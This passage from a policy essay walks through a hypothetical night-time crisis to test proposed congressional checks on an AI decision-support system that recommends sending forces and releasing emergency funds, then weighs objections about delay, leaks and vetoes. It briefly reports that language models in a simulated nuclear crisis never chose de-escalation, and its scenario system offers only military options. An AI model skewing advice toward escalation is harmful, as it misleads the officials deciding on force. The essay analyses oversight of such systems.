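The following hypothetical case assumes that Congress has enacted all the measures above. At 02:00 on a Saturday, during a tense month, an AI decision-support system reports a 67% chance that a rival will attack an American base within 24 hours. It recommends sending a destroyer and two bomber squadrons to the region and declaring an emergency to release $900 million for shelters and other construction at the base.

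| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The warning arrives | The system issues no orders and saves its inputs, version and options. Committee staff already have its error rates, because the president reported the system to Congress months ago |
| 03:00 | A missile analyst, a diplomat and a lawyer review the warning | They can see what the score is based on, and their written dissents go to Congress |
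| 05:00 | A second agency checks with its own radar satellite | It must answer in writing by this time |
| 06:00 | The president decides which forces to send | He must consult congressional leaders before the forces move, if possible |
| 08:00 | He declares an emergency | Officials may commit $50 million now, and the other $850 million only if the second agency has confirmed the threat |
| 14:00 | A drone attacks the base, and automated defences shoot it down | The advance authorisation covers the interception but not a strike on the launch site |
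| 06:00 Monday | 48 hours have passed since the forces moved | The president must report to Congress in writing |
| Day 10 | The power to spend the emergency money expires | Both chambers must vote to continue it |

At 03:00 the analyst finds that most of the score comes from the movement of fuel trucks, which also moved before an exercise last spring. Every option on the screen involves sending forces, so the diplomat adds the option of telephoning the rival's military. Such a gap is plausible, since Küsters and Conradie describe a simulated nuclear crisis in which three recent language models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure.

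The check at 05:00 matters most. The warning's 67% chance of an attack assumes the same error rates as the earlier alarm example and a crisis in which one period in 50 brings an attack. That chance rises to 99.5% if an equally accurate satellite independently confirms the threat, and falls back to 2% if the satellite finds nothing.

If it finds nothing, a 2% chance of attack may still justify sending a destroyer to protect the base, but it is a weak argument for bombers and for $900 million. When the drone arrives at 14:00, the estimate has to change again. Under the rules, Congress receives both assessments, the dissents and the time of each decision, but the rules don't decide whether the president was right to wait.

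Now suppose that the White House controls the facts. It tells the second agency to rely on the first agency's data, so the second agency confirms the threat. The experts are absent from the briefing, and congressional leaders hear "67%, confirmed" and nothing about the fuel trucks. The consultation takes place, the remaining $850 million becomes available and the Monday report is on time, but none of these steps works as a check. The earlier determination may help a little, because committee staff know how often the system is wrong. The limit on the automated defences and the expiry date still hold, because neither depends on what the president says about the threat. On day 10 he needs a majority, and he may well get it if legislators have seen only his version. They therefore need their own images and staff.

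An executive that ignores the law can evade more of the rules. It can skip the consultation, withhold the report, delete the records, or order the strike on the launch site and call it defence. Defense Priorities' *Only the legislative branch has the constitutional authority to declare war* says that consultation means more than informing legislators after the decision, but no one can force a president to consult them beforehand. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, links the failure of the War Powers Resolution to presidents acting alone and to judges' retreat from disputes over war powers.

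Spending rules last longer than the other rules in this situation because spending money requires the cooperation of many people. A contracting officer has to sign, and a supplier wants to know that it will be paid. A determined president can still get around them, as the border wall contracts showed. The rules also don't stop a president from moving a destroyer that Congress has already paid for, because that needs no new contract.

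Presidents often comply with laws that restrict their use of the military, even while objecting that the laws are unconstitutional, according to research that Deeks cites. A clear rule can therefore influence a president even if he denies that it binds him.

### Delay, leaks, routine consent and vetoes

Delay is a serious objection. In the report by Erskine, Osonde Osoba imagines a state whose careful AI procedures lengthen its decisions so much that its threats no longer deter anyone. Governments have also been slow without AI. Under President Obama, US agencies argued for weeks over whether to warn other countries before sabotaging computer services that Islamic State was using on their territory.

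Most of these measures apply before or after a crisis. In the Saturday case, the automated defences respond without waiting for approval, and the second check takes two hours. That would be too long if missiles were already in the air, but then the advance authorisation would apply. For slower decisions, a deadline prevents an agency from blocking a response by staying silent. If the second agency fails to answer by 05:00, the rules can release a small sum and send the dispute to congressional leaders.

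Telling more people about a secret also makes a leak more likely. The covert-action model limits this risk by informing only certain leaders and committees. An AI Determination would disclose less than a covert-action finding, since it would describe a tool and not a coming operation. Executives leak as well, as when officials discussed the Yemen attack in front of a journalist. But if only eight members know that a warning was weak, and they are not allowed to tell the others, hundreds of their colleagues will vote without the most important fact. A classified session open to every member before the day-10 vote would inform more of them, but it would also increase the risk of a leak.

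Legislators may also approve whatever they receive, and *Delegating War Powers* gives good historical reason to expect this. No procedure can give them the will to refuse, but a recorded vote makes each of them answer for the decision. They don't have to do so when a war continues because nobody managed to stop it. If the government had to publish an unclassified summary of its evidence before the vote, legislators' opponents could quote it when challenging how they voted.

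The president's veto is the hardest obstacle, because nearly all these measures need a statute. Deeks therefore doubted that Congress could amend the War Powers Resolution and suggested smaller changes. One would require the 48-hour reports on cyber operations to go to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees as well as the defence committees, and to cover operations against any country. A president who wanted a National Defense Authorization Act for other reasons might accept such a change as part of it.

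Each chamber of Congress can create a committee, hire specialists within its budget, hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. It can also refuse new money, and a president who vetoes a spending bill because of its conditions loses the money in it too. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could therefore ask for Maven's contracts and test records in their first week, and make access to them a condition of the war funding that the administration still wants.
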